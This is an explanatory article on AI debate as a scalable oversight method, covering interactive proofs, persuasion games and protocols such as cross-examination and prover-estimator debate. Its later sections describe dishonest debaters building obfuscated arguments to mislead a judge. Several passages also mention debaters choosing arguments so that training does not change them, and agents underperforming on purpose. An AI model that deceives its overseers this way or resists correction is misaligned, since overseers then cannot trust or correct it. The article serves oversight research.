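# AI debate as an interactive proof and as a persuasion game

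## AI debate and the two ways of modelling it

AI debate is a proposed method of training AI systems to answer questions when the people training them cannot check the answers unaided. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue before a judge, who is either a person or a weaker AI model. The judge decides which debater won, and that verdict is the reward used to train both systems. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

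Developers often train an AI system by having people rate what it does, which works as long as people can tell good work from bad. Someone who could never program a robot to do a backflip can still recognise a good one. But the same person may be unable to find the one subtle mistake in a very long proof. Developers could train a second system to point out mistakes, but its objections might be wrong, and so might the first system's replies. In a debate, the two systems keep objecting and replying until they reach something that the judge can settle. Researchers call the general problem of supervising work that people can't easily check scalable oversight. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. Such a project involves many small decisions, and a bad one may leave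 no obvious trace in the final paper. For example, the agent might compute hundreds of subgroup statistics and then write up the most surprising.

AI researchers also use the word "debate" for methods in which several models discuss a question and then take a majority vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes these methods from debate before a judge, which is the only kind this section covers.

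Two mathematical descriptions fit this kind of debate. Computer scientists treat it as an interactive proof, in which the judge has too little computing power to work out the answer. Economists have models of persuasion in which the judge can reason perfectly well but has not seen the facts.

### The rules of the game

Irving and colleagues define the simplest version in five steps.

1. Both debaters receive a question.
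2. Each debater states an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and names a winner.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss, and each plays to maximise its own probability of winning.

The judge follows an instruction in ordinary language, such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The debaters learn by self-play, as the Go program AlphaZero did. The system plays against a copy of itself, so it faces a harder opponent each time it improves. Human judges are slow and expensive, so Irving and colleagues suggest training another model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most of the games. After training, the developers can stop after step 2, so that the system gives its answer without a debate.

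Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters follow one line of objection and reply rather than listing everything relevant to the choice, such as the beaches or the summer temperature. A debater who abandons that line (Alice suddenly switching to Hawaii, for example) has in effect admitted that Bali beat Alaska, and should lose. Irving and colleagues picture all the possible arguments as an enormous tree, and a debate as a single path through it. When both sides play well, that path is evidence about the whole tree, just as one game between two strong Go players is evidence about which opening moves were good.

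The argument for why either debater should tell the truth uses two terms from game theory. In a *zero-sum game*, such as chess, one player's gain is the other's loss. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose at random with equal probabilities, because an opponent could exploit any other strategy. Equilibria matter for debate because self-play keeps training each debater to respond better to the other, so if training settles anywhere, we would expect it to settle at an equilibrium.

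Irving and colleagues base their case on the central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in the debate game. If this is true, a liar facing a competent opponent loses and has a reason to change strategy. They also hope that in every Nash equilibrium both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, that ordinary training methods can get close to such an equilibrium and stay there, and that the resulting systems are about as capable as systems trained without such precautions. They do not claim to have proved any of this for human judges. They call the central claim empirical, and it could well hold for questions about passports but fail for questions on which the judge has a strong prejudice.

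Under these rules both debaters may defend the same answer, so neither has to lie. Some experiments remove that choice. In the experiments of *AI safety via debate*, the experimenters made one player honest and the other a liar. They reasoned that if the honest player beats every liar, then honesty is the best strategy and training would find it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) assigns each debater one of two opposing statements, in a prompt that announces three rounds of argument, makes winning the primary objective and forbids conceding. Such experiments can show which side tends to win, but they can't directly show which answer a debater would have chosen freely, and the original game depends on that choice.

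### A ledger of 1,024 payments

A small example helps compare the two descriptions. A company's ledger records 1,024 payments, of which either 768 or 256 are irregular. Before any payment is inspected, the two possibilities are equally likely. One debater says the number is 768, and the other says it is 256. Both know every entry in the ledger. The judge has to decide which debater is right but can inspect only a few payments, and each inspection reveals only whether that payment is irregular.

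Whichever number is right, the ledger contains at least 256 irregular payments and at least 256 regular ones. Each debater can therefore find examples that seem to support its side, so a few examples taken at face value do not show which number is right.

Both research traditions have examples much like this one. In a discussion of computing power, Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about how many prime numbers lie below some very large bound, where anyone can check a single number but nobody can check them all. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) uses a model of information. In its example, a politician wants to know whether minimum-wage increases have gone with higher or lower productivity, and consults two economists with opposite biases. Of 40 past increases, 32 support one side and 8 the other, and the politician thinks each side is equally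 likely to have the 32. Each economist has to submit four supporting cases. Both can always do so, so the politician learns nothing from the mere fact that four such cases exist.

### A judge short of computing power

Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the resources needed to solve them grow with the size of the question. If the question takes *n* symbols to write down, an algorithm runs in *polynomial time* when its number of steps stays below some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. Theorists use polynomial time as a rough approximation of what is feasible. For *n* = 100, an algorithm that needs *n*³ steps takes one million, while one that needs 2ⁿ steps takes about 10³⁰, too many for any computer.

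Three classes of yes-or-no question recur in work on debate:

- **P** contains the questions that a polynomial-time algorithm can answer.
- **NP** contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. Whether a large sudoku grid has a solution is an example: finding the solution may take very long, but checking a completed grid is quick.
- **PSPACE** contains the questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limit on the number of turns is one of them. A winning first move has to survive every reply, and every reply to the next move, so no short proof is in sight.

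PSPACE contains NP, which contains P. Most theorists believe that the three classes differ, though nobody has proved it. In slides on debate, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras motivate the method by the gap between P and NP, where verifying a solution is easier than finding one. Irving and colleagues match each class to a way of training AI. P corresponds to imitating answers that people can produce themselves, and NP to training a single system whose answers people can check. PSPACE corresponds to debate, because with perfect play a polynomial-time judge can in theory settle any question in that class.

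An *interactive proof* is an exchange of messages by which a judge with limited computing power checks a claim made by a far more powerful party that it does not trust. Complexity theorists call the debater a prover and the judge a verifier. In this model, the judge could look up any entry in the ledger but has no time to check them all. (A real computer would count 1,024 entries instantly, so the number has to stand in for something like 2¹⁰⁰.) A good set of rules has two properties. *Completeness* means that a debater with a true claim can defend it successfully whatever the opponent does. *Soundness* means that the judge rejects a false claim whatever its defender says or, in the weaker version that Li and colleagues use, that an opponent who follows the rules honestly defeats it with overwhelming probability. Neither property depends on how plausible the claim looked at the start.

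### A judge short of information

Economists begin with exactly that plausibility. The *prior* is the probability that the judge gives to a possibility before seeing any evidence, and the *posterior* is the probability afterwards. *Bayes' rule* connects them. If *e* is the evidence, then

$$P(768 \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid 768)\,P(768)}{P(e \mid 768)\,P(768) + P(e \mid 256)\,P(256)}$$

Suppose the judge draws one payment from the ledger at random and finds it irregular. The probability of this is 3/4 if 768 payments are irregular and 1/4 if 256 are. Each case has a prior of 1/2, so the posterior for 768 is (3/4 × 1/2) / (3/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/2) = 3/4.

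The calculation is valid only because the judge drew the payment at random. If the debater arguing for 768 hands over an irregular payment, the judge has to use different numbers in the formula, and these depend on what the debater would have handed over had the truth been 256. To work out *P*(*e* | 256), the judge now has to work out the strategy of an interested party, so applying Bayes' rule requires game theory.

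In an economic model of persuasion, the debater is a sender and the judge is a receiver. The judge cannot see the facts in dispute but knows the prior, the rules and what each debater wants, and can draw every correct inference from them without effort. The models differ in what a sender can do with its knowledge. In cheap talk, it can make any claim, true or false, and nobody can check it. In verifiable disclosure, it can hide evidence but not forge it. In Bayesian persuasion, it commits in advance to a rule for how its signals will depend on the truth. Economists measure success on average over the prior, by how often the judge is right or how much the judge loses by being wrong. An interactive proof, however, has to work in every possible case, including the one most convenient for a liar.

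### Which description has dominated, and who wants the other

Theoretical work on AI debate has mostly used complexity theory. Irving and colleagues assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes pointed out in 2020 that a debater with limited power can build a dishonest argument that its equally limited opponent cannot efficiently refute, and much of the theory since then has been an attempt to design rules that work despite this problem. The line of work that Li and colleagues build on treats human judgement as a black-box *oracle*, a source of answers that the debaters and the judge can query but not inspect. Li and colleagues write that all earlier theory of debate does this, but Heckett and Conitzer's model has no such oracle. Its judge has a prior over possible states of the world and announces in advance how the debaters' arguments will determine the winner.

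Many experiments on AI debate have tested a judge who lacks information rather than computing power. In 2018 few AI systems could out-think a human judge, so Irving and colleagues gave the debaters more knowledge instead, showing them a picture of which the judge saw only a few pixels. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, empirical work frequently studies judges who similarly lack decisive evidence, typically a text that only the debaters can read. The best-developed theory is about a judge with limited computing power, so success in these tests is at best indirect evidence for the theorems.

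The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, has asked economists to take up the question. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research that began with over £15 million and, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, later grew to £27 million. In *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, the part of the fund's research agenda meant for economists, the institute asks how debate protocols interact with optimal information revelation by AI systems that may have their own objectives, and under what assumptions those protocols fail. It suggests looking for tools in research on cheap talk, verifiable disclosure and persuasion.

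Some of the institute's further questions concern what the standard economic models leave out. A human expert's preferences are normally fixed, but training changes an AI debater's preferences in response to what it did in earlier debates, and a debater that knows this may choose its arguments to avoid being changed. The institute also notes that much alignment work models limited rationality only through computational constraints, and asks whether other ways of modelling it would give the debate game different equilibria.

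UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists ten open problems about debate protocols, one of which is to find counterparts of recent debate theorems in a more natively Bayesian setting. The institute warns that even basic Bayesian inference over polynomial-sized graphs takes exponential time in general. The Bayesian judge in a persuasion game may therefore need more computing power than the judge in an interactive proof has.

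One of the first 60 grants went to the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, a preliminary paper from September, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) study how to reward AI agents whose preferences and abilities are unknown, assuming that an agent can conceal an ability but cannot fake one. Their five worked examples include agents that underperform on purpose and a weak monitor that oversees a stronger system, but not the debate game. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025), which also acknowledges a grant from the institute, is closer to the debate game, and Bergemann and colleagues credit it with showing how competition among biased agents can induce truth-telling in a persuasion game.

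## Debate as an interactive proof

To find out how much a judge can learn from a debate, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm, H. It runs in polynomial time, reads the question and what the debaters have written, and outputs 1 for yes or 0 for no. The debaters, Alice and Bob, have unlimited computing power. Alice argues for yes and Bob for no. The range of questions H can settle depends on how many turns the debaters take.

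### From one answer to a long debate

With no debaters at all, the judge computes H(*q*) alone and can settle only questions in P. Now let Alice write one message, *x*, before the judge decides. She can obtain a yes exactly when some message works:

$$\exists x\; H(q,x)=1$$

The symbol ∃ means "there is". This is the class NP, and *x* is the short proof, such as the completed sudoku grid.

If Bob may reply with a message *y*, Alice needs a message that survives every reply. With ∀ for "for all", she wins when

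$$\exists x\,\forall y\; H(q,x,y)=1$$

Suppose that *q* is a logical formula with 100 true-or-false variables, and the question is whether some shorter formula always gives the same result. Alice writes down a shorter formula. A judge working alone has no known quick way to confirm that the two always agree, because there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to set the variables. But if they ever disagree, Bob can name a setting where they do, and the judge only has to evaluate both formulas on that setting. The order of the turns matters because if Bob had to name his setting first, Alice could easily find a shorter formula that agreed with the original on that setting, which wouldn't show that the two agree on the others.

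Every further turn adds another ∃ for Alice or ∀ for Bob. Any fixed number of turns gives one level of what complexity theorists call the polynomial hierarchy, a ladder of classes that starts with P and NP. If the number of turns can grow as a fixed power of the length of the question, the condition becomes

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\ldots)=1$$

and the class is PSPACE.

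### Why optimal debate decides exactly PSPACE

Irving and colleagues prove this in two lines by citing a textbook. The underlying theorem comes from *Alternation* (Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer, 1981), which studies machines whose computations branch. At some branch points the machine accepts if at least one branch leads to acceptance, and at others only if all of them do. Feigenbaum (1998), in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, describes this as a game in which two players of unlimited computational power argue before a polynomial-time referee. Chandra and colleagues proved that these branching machines, given polynomial time, decide exactly the questions that an ordinary machine decides with polynomial memory. The proof has two halves.

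*A machine with polynomial memory can work out who wins a debate.* The possible debates form a tree, in which each path is one debate and ends with a verdict from H. A position where Alice moves is a win for her if at least one next position is, and a position where Bob moves is a win for her only if every next position is. The machine walks through the tree one path at a time and passes these results back towards the start. It stores only its present position and the results it still needs, which takes polynomial memory, although the walk may take exponentially long.

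*Alice and Bob can debate any question in PSPACE.* Take a machine M that answers the question using memory *S*. A *configuration* is a complete snapshot of M at one moment. There are at most *c^S* configurations, for some constant *c*, and a machine that returned to an earlier one would repeat the same steps forever. So if M answers yes, it does so within *c^S* steps. Choose *m* proportional to *S* so that 2^*m* is at least *c^S*. The debate runs as follows.

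1. Alice writes down a configuration in which M answers yes, and claims that M gets there from its starting configuration within 2^*m* steps.
2. She writes down the configuration that M supposedly reaches halfway.
3. Bob picks the half he disputes, either from the start to the midpoint or from the midpoint to the end. The debate continues about that half only, which covers at most 2^(*m*−1) steps.
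4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until the disputed stretch is a single step of M. The judge checks it against M's rules.

If Alice's original claim is true, she can name the real midpoint every time. Both halves are then true, so the last step passes the check whichever halves Bob picks. If her claim is false, at least one half is false whatever midpoint she names, because two true halves would make the whole claim true. Bob picks a false half each time, and the last step fails. The debate has *m* rounds with messages of length about *S*, so its total length is about *S*², which is polynomial. A machine with 1,000 bits of memory can run for about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, but Alice and Bob need only about 1,000 halvings to find the disputed step.

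Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for simulating a physical process over an exponential number of steps. They add that it works only if the process is deterministic. If each step is random, Alice and Bob may honestly arrive at different midpoints.

### Settling the ledger by halves

The same trick works for the ledger of 1,024 payments. Suppose every fourth payment is irregular, 256 in total, but Alice claims there are 768. She has to say how many are in each half of the ledger, and the judge checks that her two numbers add up to 768. She says 384 and 384. Each half contains 128, so both numbers are wrong and Bob can pick either half. He picks the first. Alice then splits her 384 into 192 and 192, and so on.

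After eight halvings, only payments 1 to 4 remain. Alice is committed to saying that three of them are irregular, but only payment 4 is. She claims that two are in the first pair and one is in the second. Her claim about the second pair is true, so Bob names the first pair. Alice has to say that payments 1 and 2 are both irregular, and Bob names payment 1. The judge looks it up, finds it regular, and rules for Bob. Alice could have split the false total differently, but whenever a total is wrong, at least one of its two parts is wrong too.

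The judge has done ten additions and looked up one payment instead of 1,024. Doubling the ledger adds one more halving, and so one more addition. For a ledger of 2¹⁰⁰ payments, which no computer could read through, the judge does 100 additions on numbers with about 10,000 binary digits in total, and still looks up one payment.

A judge who can draw payments at random could settle this dispute without the debaters, since the majority among eleven random draws points to the wrong total only about 3 per cent of the time. But if the disputed totals were 768 and 767, random draws would be useless unless they covered most of the ledger, whereas halving would take exactly as much work as before.

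Irving and colleagues apply halving to the prime numbers below 2^*n*. Alice states how many there are in total and how many lie in the lower half of the range, Bob says which half she has miscounted, and after *n* rounds the judge tests a single number. The fastest counting method they cite takes about 2^(*n*/2) steps. For *n* = 100 that is about 10¹⁵ steps, whereas the debate needs only 100 subtractions and one test of whether a number is prime. The judge can run that test unaided, but in the ledger example the judge also has to trust that the entry is genuine. Irving and colleagues say that debate in general requires a reliable way to settle the final claim, since nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin is never uncovered.

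### Proofs with a single debater

Since the 1980s, complexity theorists have studied how a weak judge can check a stronger party's claims. They began with one debater and no opponent. In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989) let the judge ask questions and toss coins, neither of which an NP judge can do.

One of their examples concerns square numbers in arithmetic where only the remainder after division by some number *N* counts. With *N* = 7, the squares are 1, 2 and 4, while 3, 5 and 6 are not. For very large *N*, nobody knows a fast general method of telling the two kinds apart. Suppose a debater claims that the number *y* is not a square. The judge picks a random *z* that shares no factor with *N* and secretly tosses a coin. On heads the judge sends the debater *z*², and on tails *y* × *z*². The debater has to say which way the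 coin fell. If *y* is not a square, then *z*² is a square and *y* × *z*² is not, so a debater with enough computing power always gets it right. If *y* is a square, either number is a random square, and the debater can only guess. A lying debater has about one chance in a million of guessing right in all of twenty rounds.

Goldwasser and colleagues define an interactive proof by two conditions, completeness and soundness, each of which may fail with a tiny probability. The judge must trust that its own coin flips are random, but it doesn't have to trust the debater or know how the debater works.

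For some years it was unclear how powerful such proofs were. According to the course notes *Lecture Notes 22*, a 1987 result by Fortnow and Sipser suggested that they might not be much more powerful than ordinary written proofs. On 27 November 1989, Nisan found a proof system with several provers for a very hard counting problem. On 13 December, Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan found one that needed only a single prover. The full theorem followed on 26 December and was later published as Shamir (1992), *IP = PSPACE*. It shows that the claims a coin-tossing judge can check in conversation with a single untrusted prover are exactly those in PSPACE.

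Debate reaches the same class. Barrington and Maciel (2000), in *Lecture 14*, present the proof as a randomised version of the halving game and find it surprising that a Bob who moves at random is as useful as a clever one. Tossing a coin to choose between the halves would not be enough. If the ledger holds 767 irregular payments and Alice claims 768, she can make a true claim about one half at every split, so the coin picks the false half all ten times with probability only 1/1,024. The 1989 proofs therefore rewrite the question as a series of claims about polynomials, which the judge tests at random points. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points, so a false claim almost always stays false at the point the judge tests.

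### Who has to be honest

In a single-prover proof, soundness holds against every possible prover, but in debate it depends on the opponent. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) includes this dependence in its formal definition. If the correct answer is yes, the judge must say yes when Alice is honest, whatever Bob does. If the correct answer is no, the judge must say no when Bob is honest, whatever Alice does. The definition does not guarantee a correct verdict when Bob fails to contest a false claim.

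In the ledger example, the judge can accept a false total if Bob challenges the wrong half. Suppose the true total is 767, Alice claims 768, and Bob challenges a half whose subtotal she gave correctly. From then on, everything Alice says about the disputed payments is correct. Her sums add up and the last payment matches her description, so the judge accepts the false total. The transcript would look the same if the total had been right and Bob had objected wrongly. The judge tosses no coins in this debate, so randomness offers no protection against the error.

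Debate therefore needs Bob to be both motivated and able to object. The zero-sum reward is meant to motivate him. In the idealised game, whichever debater is right has a strategy that wins against any opponent. That debater must win in a Nash equilibrium, because otherwise it would gain by switching to that strategy, so the verdict is correct. This argument holds only if both debaters care only about the verdict, training reaches an equilibrium, and Bob can find the false half. A debater with limited computing power may be sure that a total is wrong without knowing where the mistake is.

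Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain why a second debater is still useful, even though proofs that hold against every prover seem preferable and, by Shamir's theorem, cover just as many questions. Shamir's theorem applies to questions with an exact mathematical definition. It is false when the computation has to consult a black box, such as a person's opinion of each passage in a long contract, but competing debaters can still make efficient checking possible.

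The ledger is such a black box if its entries follow no formula. Suppose a lone debater could convince the judge that exactly 768 payments are irregular, with the judge looking up only ten of them. If one of the 768 irregular payments, chosen at random, is changed to a regular one, the claim becomes false, but the debater can send the same messages as before. The judge notices only if the changed payment is among the ten, which happens with a probability of at most 10/768, or about 1.3 per cent. No questions the judge could ask a single debater would fix this. Adding an opponent does, because Bob knows which payment changed and can direct the judge to it. This is a strong argument for using debate to supervise AI, since nobody can write human judgement down as a formula. But the judge's guarantee then depends on Bob instead of on the judge's own coin flips.

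The idea of letting provers compete also predates AI debate. Kol and Raz (2014), in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*, trace it to Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz. They state the underlying assumption that the prover who is right is honest and follows the protocol, while the other may do anything. In their application, a customer sends the same computation to two cloud companies and can rely on the result if at least one of them is reliable. That assumption may be reasonable for two independent firms, but it is a stronger one for two copies of the same AI model, trained in the same way.

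In the games that Feige and Kilian analysed in 1997, each prover exchanges private messages with the judge, and neither sees what the other has said. Kol and Raz summarise the results: one round of this questioning settles exactly the questions in PSPACE, and polynomially many rounds settle everything in EXP, the class of questions that an algorithm can answer in exponential time. EXP contains PSPACE and is probably larger. Private questioning helps because a prover can't tailor its answers to what the other has said. In AI debate as Irving and colleagues propose it, both debaters read the whole transcript, so the game stays within PSPACE. Feigenbaum calls the link between PSPACE and open games of this kind extremely robust. It holds when one player moves at random, and even when the referee reads only a few bits of the game.

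### Why Irving and colleagues call it an analogy

Irving and colleagues write that their complexity arguments "are analogies only". They don't expect any practical learning algorithm to solve every problem in PSPACE, as the debaters in the theorem can. They conclude only that, in principle, a system trained by debate could be limited by its models and by how well developers can train them, rather than by the judge's weakness.

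The theorem also idealises the judge, because it lets the designer choose H to suit the problem. For the ledger, H adds numbers and looks up one payment; for the machine M, it checks one step against M's rules. A human judge has existing habits and prejudices, and may be swayed by a sentence that H would ignore. The proof does not show whether questions about, say, economic policy break down into steps that such a judge gets right, so the central claim about lying and refuting lies remains empirical.

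### How much of a debate the judge has to read

A polynomial-time judge may have to do more work than a person can. Reading a million-character question once is well within polynomial time, but no developer could pay people to do that for every training example. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures a problem's *debate query complexity*, which is the smallest number of bits the judge has to inspect, in the question and the transcript together, to be certain of the right verdict. The transcript can be as long as the debaters like, since only the bits the judge inspects are counted.

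Their main tool is cross-examination, which Barnes and Christiano brought into debate in 2020. The computation that answers the question can be written as a circuit of simple gates, each combining two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts this or points to one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. For a circuit of *s* gates, the judge reads log₂ *s* + 3 bits: log₂ *s* for Bob's pointer, and three for the gate's two inputs and the output Alice gave for it. If that output is wrong, Bob wins. If it is right, Alice wins, unless it is the circuit's final output and supports Bob.

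Suppose the question is whether at least 512 of the ledger's 1,024 payments are irregular. Five gates are enough to add three bits, and counting the irregular payments takes about a thousand such additions, so the circuit has fewer than 2¹³ gates. The judge therefore needs at most 13 + 3 = 16 bits. Unlike in the halving debate, the judge does not have to check Alice's sums, because Bob will point out any that are wrong.

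This saving applies to every problem that debate can decide, because the debaters can debate the judge's own computation. In any debate with a polynomial-time judge, Alice and Bob can argue as usual without the judge reading the transcript. Alice then writes out, gate by gate, the calculation the judge would have used to reach its verdict, and Bob points to a mistake if there is one. The calculation has polynomial size, say *n*^*k* gates for a question of *n* bits, so the new judge inspects about *k* log₂ *n* + 3 bits. This is O(log *n*), meaning at most some constant times log *n*.

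Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove the converse. Each bit the judge reads has two possible values, so a judge who reads ℓ bits can look at fewer than 2^ℓ different positions across all possible runs. If ℓ is a constant times log *n*, that number is polynomial. The debaters can then skip the rounds that the judge would never look at, and the judge's whole method fits into a lookup table of polynomial size. The problems that need only O(log *n*) bits are therefore exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE where the judge also gets a polynomial-sized advice string that depends on the length of the question but not on its content.

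The same counting gives a lower limit on the number of reads. If changing any one of the question's *n* bits could change the answer, the judge must be able to reach every bit, which takes at least log₂ *n* reads. For the ledger, the limit is 10 reads, while cross-examination needs 16. If the judge may toss coins and err up to a third of the time, the limit falls by at most three reads.

An older result looks even better. *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1995) shows that for any question in PSPACE, a judge who tosses O(log *n*) coins can pick the winner with high probability after reading only a constant number of bits of the debate. The two results are compatible because the 1995 model counts only the bits the judge reads from the debate, while debate query complexity also counts those read from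 the question. When the question includes a million lines of code, debate query complexity is closer to the amount a human judge would have to read.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that the amount of human oversight needed grows with log *n* rather than with the difficulty of the task, and estimate around 20 queries for an input of one million bits. That figure is just log₂ of a million. Their own upper bound gives about 43 bits for a judge whose calculation takes *n*² gates, and about 63 for one whose calculation takes *n*³ gates. Their conclusion still holds because these numbers are also tiny.

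How far it carries over to people is much less certain. A human judge reads sentences, not bits, and may need the surrounding pages to understand one. The theory doesn't count the debaters' work, although in the *n*² case Alice writes out a trillion gate values. The judge also depends on Bob even more than before, since it looks only where he points. Cross-examination also requires everyone to know the judge's circuit. Nobody has such a circuit for a person's judgement, and one exists for a large language model acting as judge, but debaters could hardly reason about it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' open problems include opaque judges, questions of human value, debaters with limited computing power, and whether debates between real language models need as few queries as the theory predicts.

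## Debaters with limited computing power

Bob wins the halving debate because he always knows which half of Alice's claim is false. The PSPACE theorem ensures this by assuming he has unlimited computing power. Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest debater can exploit that.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

The problem came up in experiments with people. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reports on an OpenAI project in which people debated physics problems in front of judges who knew little physics. The experimenters kept finding tricks that helped dishonest debaters, and kept changing the rules to stop them. Some debaters dodged questions, so the experimenters made debaters commit to a list of claims, one of which went on to the next round. Others used a word in one sense early on and another later, so the experimenters let the opponent question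 the debater's teammate, who had seen the debate only up to the point where the word first appeared.

One trick survived all the changes. An *obfuscated argument* is a false argument broken into so many plausible steps that neither debater can find the faulty one. Barnes and Christiano show how to build one in formal logic. Suppose Alice has to defend a false claim, F. She picks a statement A that neither debater can settle and that is about as likely to be true as false. She then makes two claims:

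1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Together these imply F. In logic, an "if... then" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So if A is false, the first claim is wrong, and if A is true, the second claim is wrong. Bob knows that exactly one claim is wrong, but he can't tell which.

Alice can split each of these claims again. To defend any claim X, she picks a new statement B and asserts "if B, then X" and "if (if B, then X), then X". When X is true, both parts are true. When X is false, exactly one part is false, and which one depends on B. After ten rounds, an argument for a false claim has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 steps, exactly one of them false. Bob can only say that each step has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being the false one. If the judge checks ten steps at random, the chance of finding it is about 1 per cent. The halving debate about the ledger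 also took ten rounds, but there Bob could count the payments in each half.

The judge can't side with Bob whenever he insists that there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest opponent could say the same about an honest Alice's 1,024 true steps. Every step the judge checks will be right if Alice is honest, and almost every step will be right if she is lying. Barnes and Christiano mapped out parts of two honest arguments from their physics debates. The debaters' largest disagreement about any final step was between roughly 100 per cent and 96 per cent confidence, and the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident to side with the honest debater.

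Barnes and Christiano also give an example with a large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Alice claims that it has no prime factor below some value and none above it. If Bob could reliably say which claim was false, he could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this argument would fool a judge, since Bob could explain that factoring a number is much harder than testing whether it is prime, so failing to find the factors proves little. They found the physics arguments harder to dismiss, and as far as they could tell, they could construct one for every physics question they studied. An expert may feel that an argument approaches a problem in an odd way, but if that feeling comes from having solved many similar problems, it's hard to justify to a judge.

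This evidence consists of worked examples, which show that skilled people can build such arguments but not how often AI systems would learn to do so.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters can only do polynomial-time computation, the judge can trust only answers in the class MA. MA contains the questions for which a "yes" answer has a polynomial-length proof that a judge can check in polynomial time using coin tosses. As far as anyone knows, MA is much smaller than PSPACE. In practice, a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would probably find a flaw if there were one. This could be because the argument is short, or because its conclusion could be wrong only if many of its steps were wrong. Most later repairs rely on the second possibility.

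### Writing the whole argument out

The first repair is doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2023. Everyone first agrees on a procedure that would settle the question in *T* steps, some of which require human judgement. For example, the procedure might be a plan for reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and one step might be to judge whether a certain study has a clear methodological flaw. The debate relies on a written record and works like the cross-examination described earlier. Alice writes down the result of every step, Bob points to one she got wrong, and the judge checks it, asking a person if necessary.

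The limit on the debaters' work is new. An honest debater needs about *T* log *T* computing steps and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge needs only a constant number of human answers, however large *T* is. The debaters use what they learned in training to predict what people would say, so the procedure can use thousands of judgements without anyone having to collect them all. Alice can't win by obfuscation because she doesn't get to choose steps that Bob can't evaluate.

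People don't always agree, so a second version lets human judgement be random. For each judgement, Alice states the probability that a person would say yes. The two debaters then jointly generate a random number, which neither can rig, to decide which answer the procedure uses. If Bob thinks a probability is wrong, he stops the debate and the judge polls people. For instance, if Bob challenges Alice's claim that three quarters of people would find a flaw in a study, she wins if the share of people polled who find one is close enough to three quarters.

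Small errors in many probabilities could add up, so this version also assumes that changing each probability by at most δ changes the probability of the final answer by less than *K*δ, for some fixed number *K*. The honest debater then wins at least three fifths of the time, and the number of human answers is proportional to *K*² and independent of *T*. But the constant of proportionality is so large that, with *K* = 1, the published protocol has the judge collect about 20 million answers. The theorem therefore shows how the number of answers grows, but not how many people a developer would need to hire.

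The bigger limitation of doubly-efficient debate is that a debater has to write out the complete argument in steps that people could check. For example, a debater that has written a large piece of software has to document in advance how and why every part works. Debate was originally attractive because two systems could follow one path through an argument far too long to write down, and doubly-efficient debate loses that advantage.

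### Putting odds on each step

*Prover-estimator debate* again follows a single path, but Bob no longer has to find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and is a revision of a 2025 paper whose main theorem contained an error. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. Bob first states how likely he thinks the disputed claim is to be true. Each round then has four stages.

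1. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into *q* subclaims.
2. Bob gives probabilities for the possible combinations of true and false subclaims.
3. A random draw from those probabilities determines whether the claim comes out true. Alice gains if the result departs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses if it departs in the other direction. Bob's reward is the opposite of hers.
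4. Alice picks one subclaim for the next round, which starts from Bob's probability for it.

In the last round, human judgement replaces the random draw. Alice also receives a reward at the start if a draw from Bob's opening probability matches her answer.

In the earlier logical argument with 1,024 steps, Bob gives F a probability of zero. When Alice splits F in two, he says that exactly one part is false and that each is equally likely to be false, which is consistent with what he said about F. He updates his odds in the same way each time Alice picks a part and splits it again. After ten rounds, he says that the remaining step is true with probability 1,023/1,024. Alice could gain from this only if she knew which step was false, but she built the argument so that neither of them would know. Her false answer therefore earns her nothing on average.

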